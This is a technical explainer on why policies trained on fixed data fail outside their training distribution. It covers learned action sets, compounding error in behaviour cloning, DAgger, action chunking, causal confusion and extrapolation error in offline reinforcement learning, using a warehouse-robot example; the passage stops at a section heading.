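# Limits of learned action sets: why systems trained on fixed data perform poorly in environments unlike their training data

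## What is a learned action set, and when is an environment unfamiliar?

A learned action set is the set of actions that a trained system chooses with more than negligible probability in a given situation. It is usually smaller than the set of actions the system could carry out. A robot arm can reach any point within its radius, and a software agent can type any command its terminal accepts, but each uses well only the part of that range its training prepared it for. This limit matters most in environments unlike the training data, such as a new building for a robot, a new city for a self-driving car, or a new hospital for a system that recommends treatments. The term is not standard. Machine learning researchers discuss the same matter using the terms support, coverage and generalisation, some of which have more than one meaning.

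Suppose a company buys a delivery robot for its warehouse. For six months human drivers steer it by remote control, and the company records what the sensors showed, what the driver did and what happened next. Engineers then train a neural network on the recordings and let it drive. The recordings are fixed data because the company collected them before training and the network cannot add to them by trying things out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from such data, represents each entry as four items: a situation, an action, the situation that followed, and a reward, which is a number scoring the result. Training means changing the network's weights. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in the current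 session without changing its weights.

### Permitted actions and learned actions

The robot's interface accepts five commands: forward, left, right, reverse and stop. These make up its action space, which contains every action the interface permits, whether or not the robot has learned to use it. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. If A is the action space and ε a small threshold, the learned action set in situation s is

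A_ε(s) = {a in A : π(a|s) > ε}.

The threshold ε is necessary because a neural network that picks from a list of options normally gives every option some probability above zero, so without a threshold every permitted action would count as learned. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models, which give many correct answers so little probability that no realistic number of attempts would produce them. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the warehouse robot reverses out of a dead end with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 attempts is about 1 percent. The paper applies its threshold to whole questions, not to single actions, so the parallel is loose, but the same reasoning applies. The size of a learned action set therefore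 depends partly on the choice of ε.

A pallet across an aisle can expose three different failures. If the only way through is to lift the pallet, the robot fails because its interface has no command for lifting. If backing out would solve the problem, the command exists, but the policy almost never issues it because the drivers went round the aisles in one direction and had no reason to reverse. The robot may also turn left, as it has done thousands of times, into a shelf that now stands where there used to be a gap. Turning left is well within its learned action set but is the wrong choice here. From a distance, all three failures look like a robot stuck in an aisle, but a lifting arm would help only with the first.

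A policy that picks the wrong action may still look skilful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues something its designers did not intend. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent avoids every obstacle on its way to the old spot. Similarly, a warehouse robot might drive without error to the loading bay that was in use last year. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage than incompetence because the agent can still use all its skills to reach a bad outcome.

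An ordinary policy also does not automatically stop in an unfamiliar environment. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) note in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that systems trained end to end by reinforcement learning (training that makes actions more likely when they led to reward) return an action in any situation, including situations entirely unlike those in training. "Stop" is one of the robot's five commands, but the policy will issue it in unfamiliar surroundings only if something in its training led it to.

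### What the recordings contain

The training distribution is the frequency with which situations, actions and outcomes occur in the training data. Its support is the set of combinations of situation and action that have a probability above zero. Suppose the company recorded 100,000 decisions, and the only three decisions to reverse were made in the charging bay. The support then includes reversing in the charging bay but not reversing in a blocked aisle.

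Coverage is how well the data represent the situations and actions that a good policy would need. If the data contain only three examples of reversing, then reversing is in the support, but its coverage is still poor. When the data contain no outcomes for an action, any estimate of its value is a guess, and a wrong guess of this kind is called extrapolation error. Work on language models also uses "coverage" for a property of the model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the term to measure the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses after its first, general round of training.

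A policy's learned action set can differ from the support of the recordings it was trained on. For example, a network may give a high probability to turning left in a place where no recorded driver turned left, because the place resembles another where drivers did.

### How an environment can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and what the system encounters in use. In the warehouse, it can take at least four forms.

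The inputs may change when the company installs new lamps, dust settles on the camera, or the robot starts its day in a corner where no recording began. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats an unusual starting position and a changed sensor as separate sources of shift, because a dusty camera changes what the robot sees but not the situation itself.

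The effects of actions may change. On a wet floor, the same "stop" command brings the robot to rest half a metre further on. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods meant to withstand such changes, divides them into altered physics, distortion of the command on its way to the motors, and delay. Delay reduced a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, since a late correction to a balancing gait ends in a fall.

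The available actions may also change, for example if the company fits a lifting fork or a fault disables reverse gear. Formal treatments often leave this out. The framework in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes a fixed action space but lets everything else vary between environments. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) is one work that drops this assumption.

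Finally, the goal may change. For example, the robot may now have to carry glassware slowly to a different bay. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) calls a change of objective a task shift and a change in the environment a domain shift.

Haider and colleagues studied a nearly identical example, a driverless vehicle that must cross a warehouse without collisions. They listed hazards absent from its training, including workers and other robots in its path, a changed layout, several goals at once, malfunctions and noisy sensors. They matched each hazard to one or two elements of the formal description: the situations, the actions, their effects, the rewards or the starting positions.

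Writers disagree about how broadly to use the term "distributional shift." Wibowo and colleagues reserve it for a change in the process that generates the robot's experience. If a policy enters a poorly recorded part of an unchanged warehouse, they call that a problem of data coverage. Levine and colleagues use the term for any gap between the data and what the policy later encounters, including gaps caused by the policy's own choices. The wider sense is more useful for learned action sets, because one wrong turn can take the robot somewhere the drivers never went, where further mistakes are more likely (compounding error). The narrower sense still helps in deciding what to repair, because it separates a changed environment from poor data coverage.

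A shift can also be invisible in the inputs until the agent acts. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left side of a space with probability 0.7 and sees its true position through a camera. The probability of starting on the left then drops to 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored at the same time. The camera still shows the agent starting on the left 70 percent of the time, so the agent can detect the change only when it moves and the image moves the wrong way.

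### Why the data alone cannot settle what happens next

Suppose the drivers carried loads of 0, 10 and 20 kilograms, and began braking 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres before a shelf. Two rules fit these records exactly. One is a straight line, with braking starting at 1 metre plus 0.02 metres for each kilogram. The other uses the distance recorded for the closest load.

| Load (kg) | Drivers braked at (m) | Straight-line rule (m) | Closest-load rule (m) |
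|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 | no record | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A robot carrying 40 kilograms, 1.6 metres from the shelf, would already be braking under the straight-line rule but still driving under the closest-load rule. The three records can't show which rule is right, and neither could more recordings at 0, 10 and 20 kilograms. If stopping distance keeps growing with weight, the robot using the closest-load rule may hit the shelf. If heavy loads switch on an auxiliary brake, the robot using the straight-line rule stops earlier than it needs to.

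The learner's inductive bias, the set of assumptions it uses to extend its examples to new cases, decides between the rules. Every learner has one, because without assumptions an unseen case could have any answer. Kirk and colleagues draw the same conclusion for policies. They argue that it is easy to construct environments in which a policy cannot generalise without strong prior knowledge of them, so generalisation depends on further assumptions, stated or not.

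Nobody writes these assumptions down in large neural networks, and some of them arise by accident. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. The resulting networks scored about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution but performed differently on stress tests that imitated conditions of use. The copies made different mistakes, whereas misleading training data would have pushed them all towards the same one. A test on held-back warehouse recordings would therefore not show which robot the company had bought.

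In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) assume a policy that is nearly optimal after every sequence of observations and actions it encountered in training, and arbitrary after every other sequence. They derive an upper limit on the reward such a policy loses. The limit combines a small error, weighted by the time spent on familiar sequences, with the largest possible loss, weighted by the time spent on unfamiliar ones. When the small error is close to zero, the limit depends almost entirely on how much time the policy spends on unfamiliar sequences.

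### Degrees of unfamiliarity

A situation is out-of-distribution when it is rare in or absent from the training distribution, and this is a matter of degree. The same warehouse at dusk is slightly unfamiliar to the robot, the company's second warehouse is more so, and a hospital corridor is much more so. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare looking for a boundary to the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and instead sort their test images by degree of shift. Performance also tends to decline gradually. When Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions, scores fell as the alterations grew stronger. Methods designed for robustness outperformed standard ones, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest.

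The size of a change poorly predicts how much performance will drop, though. In the same benchmark, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, kept 95 percent of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity but 33 percent under the strongest blur. Brightening the images altered them about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely reduced performance.

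A system can perform well outside its training data, because distance from the data matters less than whether the system's assumptions still hold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, describes a model outside its training set as "basically guessing", with failure "almost guaranteed", but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a counterexample from a simple mathematical task. A formula fitted to data from a limited region implied that the target function repeats at regular intervals. Under that assumption, the training data determined the answers to 56.3 percent of a set of distant queries, and the formula got these right to within computer rounding error. Six neural networks without the assumption missed the same queries by 4.43 on average, although the function's values always lie between −1 and 1. The data and the assumption together did not determine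 the answers to the other 43.7 percent.

Much of what a system meets in practice is a new combination of familiar parts. The drivers recorded wet floors and ramps, but never a wet ramp. Kirk and colleagues call the ability to recombine known parts and rules systematicity, as when a robot that has mastered stacking builds an arrangement it has not seen. Levine and colleagues suggest that a cooking robot could probably learn to make onion and carrot soup from recordings of an onion soup and a carrot soup. Whether this works depends on how the policy represents the parts. Mustakim and Lehnert analyse a version of the children's game of hot and cold, in which an agent learns only whether its last step took it nearer to a hidden goal. In training, the agent starts within three steps of the goal, and in testing it starts further away. An agent that tracks its history as one of eight directions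 of movement can still find the goal in nearly the shortest time, because the longer journey contains nothing new when described that way, whereas an agent that memorised an action for each position would have no learned action for the new starting positions.

### Three claims open to test

The definitions do not settle how tight the limit is in practice. Three claims address this. The first is that a policy trained on fixed data acts well in and near the data's support and becomes unreliable beyond it. The second is that a larger action space does not remove this limit, so a robot given a new fork has a new command but has not learned when to use it. The third is that failures of deployed systems reflect this limit and do not come mainly from broken parts or bad instructions. A model that mastered an environment designed to be unfamiliar, without gathering new information as it went, would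 count against the first claim.

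## Why does a system trained by imitation fail once it leaves its examples?

The most direct way to train the warehouse robot is to make it copy its drivers. Behaviour cloning, as researchers call this method, treats driving as a prediction problem: given what the sensors showed, predict what the driver did. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible over the N recorded decisions:

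L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded situation and aᵢ is the action the driver took. The quantity shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the drivers' actions.

A situation that no driver entered adds nothing to this sum, so only the network's inductive bias determines what the policy does there, as with the 40-kilogram load. Recordings of skilled drivers contain few examples of getting out of trouble, because skilled drivers rarely get into it.

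A robot's actions change what it sees next, so differences between its training data and its environment affect it more than they affect a program that sorts photographs, where a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy influences its own future inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Behaviour cloning reduces error in the situations the human demonstrators reached, but the robot's performance depends on its error in the situations it reaches itself.

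### How small errors compound

Suppose the policy has a 1 percent chance of error at each step while it is on the drivers' routes, a delivery takes 100 steps, and the robot never finds its way back after an error. The probability that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the probability that it is off course is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the delivery gives the expected number of steps off course:

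Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

The policy would be 99 percent accurate in a test on held-back recordings, but the robot spends more than a third of its time off course.

For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the chance of being off course at step t is at most tε, so the expected number of steps off course is at most εT(T+1)/2, or about 50 in the example. This bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps where an error can occur and more steps remaining after an error.

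If the robot makes an average of one error per 100 steps and always gets back on course within 5 steps, it loses at most 5 steps per 100 on average. This requires the error rate to stay at 1 percent in every situation the robot reaches, including those just after a mistake, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

| Steps in the task | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Quadratic estimate, εT(T+1)/2 | Upper limit with recovery within 5 steps |
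|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 11 | 12.75 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 37 | 50.5 | 5 |
| 200 | 114 | 201 | 10 |

Ross and Bagnell proved a more general bound. If J(π) is the total cost of running policy π, J(π*) is the demonstrator's cost, and no single step costs more than 1, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For the 100-step delivery, the extra cost could be as high as 100, twice the estimate in the table, because the theorem limits only the average error rate and the errors may fall at the worst moments. A robot that always errs on the first step but would match the drivers on the other 99 has an error rate of 1 percent on the recordings, yet it fails the whole delivery.

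*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. It cites a case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. If the program errs 1 percent of the time when it reads the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected errors in 100 items when it reads its own output.

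In all of these calculations, the robot starts on a route the drivers used. In a rearranged warehouse, it may be off those routes from the first step, and then even perfect accuracy on the recordings does not limit the loss.

### DAgger

Since the recordings lack the robot's own mistakes, one remedy is to collect them. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

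1. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the demonstrator gives the action that he or she would have taken.
3. Engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

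DAgger does not train on a fixed dataset, because the learner adds to the data by acting. In early rounds, the demonstrator can take control for a random share of the steps to keep a poor first policy from filling the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee depends on two quantities. One is ε_N, the average error of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, over the situations visited in all N rounds. The other is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

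J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. With u = 5, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.01, the middle term is 5, as in the recovery example. The loss now grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The improvement disappears if mistakes are irreversible. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can end the journey even if an expert takes over afterward, so u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again. The error ε_N must also be small, so a single policy must be able to match the demonstrator in both ordinary and awkward situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, a condition deep networks generally do not meet.

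Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A simple linear controller learned to imitate a person's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 examples, the controller kept the kart from falling off at all.

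The second game was *Super Mario Bros.*, and the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of jumping from right beside one. Jumping was in the action space, and the controller had learned to do it from a few steps further back, but it was missing from the learned action set at Mario's position. When DAgger's controllers reached that position in early rounds, the planner supplied the correct action, and they learned to get free. They travelled about 3,000 units on stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300.

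The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where character accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. There the program's earlier output affected only one part of its input, the previous letter, so a mistake could do less harm to later predictions.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound gave researchers a reason to prefer methods like DAgger to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this reason is weaker than it looked. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective given above, which is also the standard objective for training language models on text. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that

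J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In this formula, J stands for reward, so the left side is the reward lost by imitating. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the task, so with a million candidate policies, a δ of 5 percent and 14,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 1 percent of R whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

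The proof uses the chance that the robot departs from its drivers' behaviour at any point in a run. This chance is the same over the robot's runs as over the drivers' runs, because when the robot first departs, it is still in a situation that the drivers reached. The loss cannot exceed R times this chance, and training with the logarithmic objective reduces the chance directly, in proportion to 1/n. The older analysis started from the average error per step and had to allow for each error spoiling a different run.

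A steady, independent error of 1 percent per step would still spoil 63 percent of 100-step deliveries and nearly all 1,000-step ones. But longer demonstrations also contain more information, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions, scattered errors of this kind must become rarer as the demonstrations lengthen. The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, while theirs accounts for how that rate changes with the data.

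Their conditions are demanding:

- The total reward must have a ceiling that does not rise with the length of the task. If every step earns its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to length, and no method can do better in general, even one that can question the demonstrator.
- If the demonstrator's choices vary at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.
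- The policy must use the same weights at every step, as modern networks do. A separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic growth, and in that case DAgger can help.
- The demonstrator's own policy must be among the candidates. A driver who hears a forklift that the robot's sensors cannot detect would break this condition.

Foster and colleagues also varied the length of two simulated tasks, controlling a two-legged walker and playing the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled reward to remove the effect of length. As runs got longer, the loss stayed level for the walker and fell slightly in BeamRider.

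### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses among five commands can match its drivers exactly for a whole run, but a robot that sets a steering angle cannot, because it might steer at 12.001 degrees where the driver steered at 12. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that a learner can estimate a smooth rule from n examples to within about 1/n and still miss the exact value every time. Proofs based on exact agreement therefore do not apply to continuous actions, where small deviations are always present and performance depends on whether they grow.

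An imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. Even so, any learner that produces a similarly simple policy can have a loss of around 1.05ᴴ times its training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the system may be unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, the factor is 2ᴴ, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case.

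The proof uses two worlds that look the same in the data but require opposite corrections. In a simplified version, let x be the robot's distance from the middle of the aisle. Its next distance is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the steering correction. The drivers always stayed at x = 0, so the recordings cannot show which world the robot is in. Suppose the policy corrects by u = kx. Setting k = −1.1 reduces the distance to zero in the first world but multiplies its size by 2.2 at every step in the second. Setting k = 0 multiplies its size by 1.1 at every step in both. No value of k shrinks the distance in both worlds.

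In the stable construction, doing nothing would be safe in either world, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. A smooth policy that does imitate the demonstrator makes one of the two worlds unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this system, random actions did better than every trained policy. The cloned policy also got worse as training went on, even while its error on held-back demonstrations fell.

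These are worst cases, so they are consistent with the results for Foster and colleagues' walker, which also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the loss from cloning grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out some or all of it before the next observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a stable system. The learned policy cannot react to a deviation during a chunk and so cannot amplify it, and the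 system's own stability shrinks the deviation before the next observation. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's error when it runs is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

The robot has to carry out the chunk to get this protection. Predicting ten actions and using only the first is not enough. Zhang and colleagues also caution that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it relies on the system being stable without feedback from the learned policy. Robot arms often get this stability from a low-level controller that pulls the arm towards each commanded position. Without that stability, the demonstrations have to include disturbances and the demonstrator's responses to them.

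Tests on chunked policies suggest that this stability is inconsistent. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked how action errors spread from individual states. Few states were clearly stable, and where the measurement was conclusive, errors often grew. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly rather than expecting it to emerge from standard imitation.

Researchers also disagree about why chunking helps in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common explanation, that a robot carrying out more actions per decision makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from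 several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, chunked policies 89.2 percent and delayed policies 94.0 percent. Delayed policies make as many decisions as single-step ones, so the number of decisions cannot explain the gain.

Lazzati and colleagues explain this by the smaller accumulated error in older observations. Suppose the robot is a distance d off course, the system does not magnify this deviation by itself, and the policy's action changes by at most d in response. The action can then add another d, so the deviation can double at every step and reach 1,024d after ten. If all ten actions depend on the observation at the start, each adds at most d, and the total is at most 11d. For chunks or delays of k steps, the deviation grows by a factor of at most about (k+1)^(H/k) over a task of H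 steps, compared with 2ᴴ for single-step policies. Zhang and colleagues get a stronger guarantee because they assume that disturbances fade, whereas Lazzati and colleagues assume only that the system does not enlarge them.

Giving a policy an earlier image along with the current one helps it copy human timing. In the Libero demonstrations, people paused at the handle before pulling a drawer open. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so it mixes waiting and moving at random. With the earlier image, it can reproduce the pause.

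Delay accounts for only part of chunking's advantage. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, single-step policies succeeded 28.0 percent of the time, delayed policies 51.6 percent and chunked policies 75.2 percent. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that this makes it behave like a group of separate predictors whose errors partly cancel. When they ran the chunked policy one step at a time with a randomly chosen delay, it kept most of the gain, succeeding 71.8 percent of the time.

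The theoretical results differ because they start from different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, cloning | A given average error per step; mistakes may be permanent | Up to quadratic |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The demonstrator labels the learner's situations and can recover from mistakes | Proportional |
| Foster and colleagues, cloning | Consistent demonstrator among the candidate policies; shared weights; capped total reward | None |
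| Simchowitz and colleagues, cloning | Continuous actions; stable but unknown system; simple single-step policy | Exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Continuous actions; stable system; long enough chunks | None beyond the error on the demonstrations |

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the demonstrations by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, but the network relies on the light as its signal to brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to use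 the road, and drives better. Relying on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's action without causing it is called causal confusion.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to play Pong and other Atari games from demonstrations. One version saw the ordinary screen, and the other saw the same screen with a small number in the corner showing the previous action, which was often a good guide to the next one. Both versions had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations. In Pong, the version with the number did better on the usual test, which measures how accurately a policy predicts held-back demonstrations, but it scored fewer points when it played.

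De Haan and colleagues reproduce other researchers' results from a driving simulation that show the same pattern. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that could not, but it covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other policy, and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because a policy that sees its own history can do well on the demonstrations by repeating its last action. Lazzati and colleagues also note that policies given a full history usually perform very poorly, but they suspect the cause is instead that the number of possible histories grows so fast that the demonstrations cover few of them.

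To correct this mistake, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. DAgger, which also requires new experience, could correct the mistake too, because the demonstrator's labels in new situations break the link between the cue and the action. However, it needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other.

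No general solution has followed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the demonstrator, and that some researchers attribute the failures to distribution shift rather than causal confusion. It also analyses a robot controller in which part of the network can match the demonstrations perfectly by copying one of its inputs. No amount of further demonstration data removes this solution, because copying matches the new data perfectly too.

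## What can fixed data say about actions nobody took?

Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards in the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning from fixed data, uses them to look for a policy better than the drivers' own. But a better policy must sometimes take different actions from the drivers, and the recordings may not show what happens after those actions.

Suppose the drivers never reversed out of a blocked aisle but always waited until someone cleared it, which earned a reward of 5. Reversing would have earned 10 in world A and 0 in world B. The worlds are otherwise identical, so they produce identical recordings, and any training method gives the same probability p of reversing in both. The expected loss, compared with the best action, is 5(1 − p) in world A and 5p in world B.

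| Probability of reversing | Loss in world A | Loss in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

The two losses always add up to 5, so every method loses at least 2.5 in one of the worlds. More recordings of drivers waiting would not change this. To do better, the company has to let the robot try reversing or make an assumption about reversing that does not come from the recordings.

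### Logs with missing actions

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies this problem in systems that make one decision at a time, such as film recommenders. The log lists each user, the film the old system showed, the user's response, and the probability that the old system would choose that film. The log has deficient support if the old system had no chance of choosing some of the films.

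A common way to estimate how well a new policy π would have done is to reweight the log:

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)] rᵢ,

where π₀ is the old policy and rᵢ is the recorded reward. If the old system showed a film 10 percent of the time and the new one would show it 50 percent of the time, each record of that film counts five times. A film that the old system never showed adds nothing to the sum, which amounts to giving it a reward of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible reward, so the learner avoids the unknown film. On a scale from −1 to 0, it is the best.

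In Sachdeva and colleagues' example on the second scale, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy gives 60 percent of its probability to unlogged actions that each earn −1, those actions account for −0.6 of its −0.7. The estimate leaves them out, so the bad policy scores −0.1 and ties with the good one, even with infinite data. In the worst case, the loss is at least the range of possible rewards multiplied by the largest share of probability that any candidate policy gives to unlogged actions.

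They compared three remedies:

- **Restrict the actions.** The designer removes unlogged actions from every policy. This makes the estimate unbiased, but it rules out a good action even if the log contains similar actions in similar situations.
- **Guess the missing rewards.** The guess can be the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a model fitted to the log.
- **Restrict the policies.** Policies may use unlogged actions, but only up to a fixed share of their probability. The log itself reveals this share, because the average of the weights π/π₀ is 1 minus the share. An average of 0.9 means that about 10 percent of the policy's choices would be unlogged actions.

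To test the three approaches, Sachdeva and colleagues turned an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset into logs with more and more actions missing. Restricting the action set worked poorly and benefited least from extra data. Predicting rewards worked well at first, but less well as the researchers withheld inputs from the prediction model. Restricting the policies worked well throughout, and they recommend it. Restricting the policies limits how much a policy can lose on unknown actions, but it cannot be used to tell which of those actions are good.

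### How value estimates go wrong

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so it also needs to estimate how each action affects later rewards. Q-learning, a standard method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a recorded step that earned reward r and led to situation s′, it moves the estimate towards a new target:

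Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′.

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The recording contains s, a, r and s′, but the maximum covers the whole action space, including commands that no driver gave in s′, and the estimates for those commands are guesses.

Taking the largest of several estimates favours the ones that are too high. Suppose all five of the robot's commands are really worth 5 in s′. The estimate for the one recorded command is exact, and each of the other four is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal chance. Every estimate is right on average, but there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one is too high, so the maximum averages about 7.8.

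That inflated number becomes part of the target for the step before, and then for the step before that. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, showed that the error after each update is at most the new error plus γ times the error from the following step. If every update adds a new error of 1 and γ is 0.9, the worst case is:

| Updates | Accumulated error |
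|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 |
| Limit | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |

With a discount of 0.99, the limit would be 100. This error builds up during training, unlike compounding error, which builds up while the robot is running.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try the overrated action, receive a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, pointed out that a learner limited to fixed data cannot make this correction, and demonstrated the effect with a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two learners used the same algorithm and the same growing set of recordings, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner trained on recordings of an expert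 soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained a simulated running robot on expert recordings. Its rewards were negative while its value estimates were large and positive, and more recordings did not help.

More varied data can help. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that trained standard algorithms on the full 50-million-step history of an agent learning Atari games. Those algorithms did about as well as ones that learned by playing. The paper's own data came from a single, partly trained agent, and many of the algorithms tested on it did worse than that agent.

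### Four repairs and their costs

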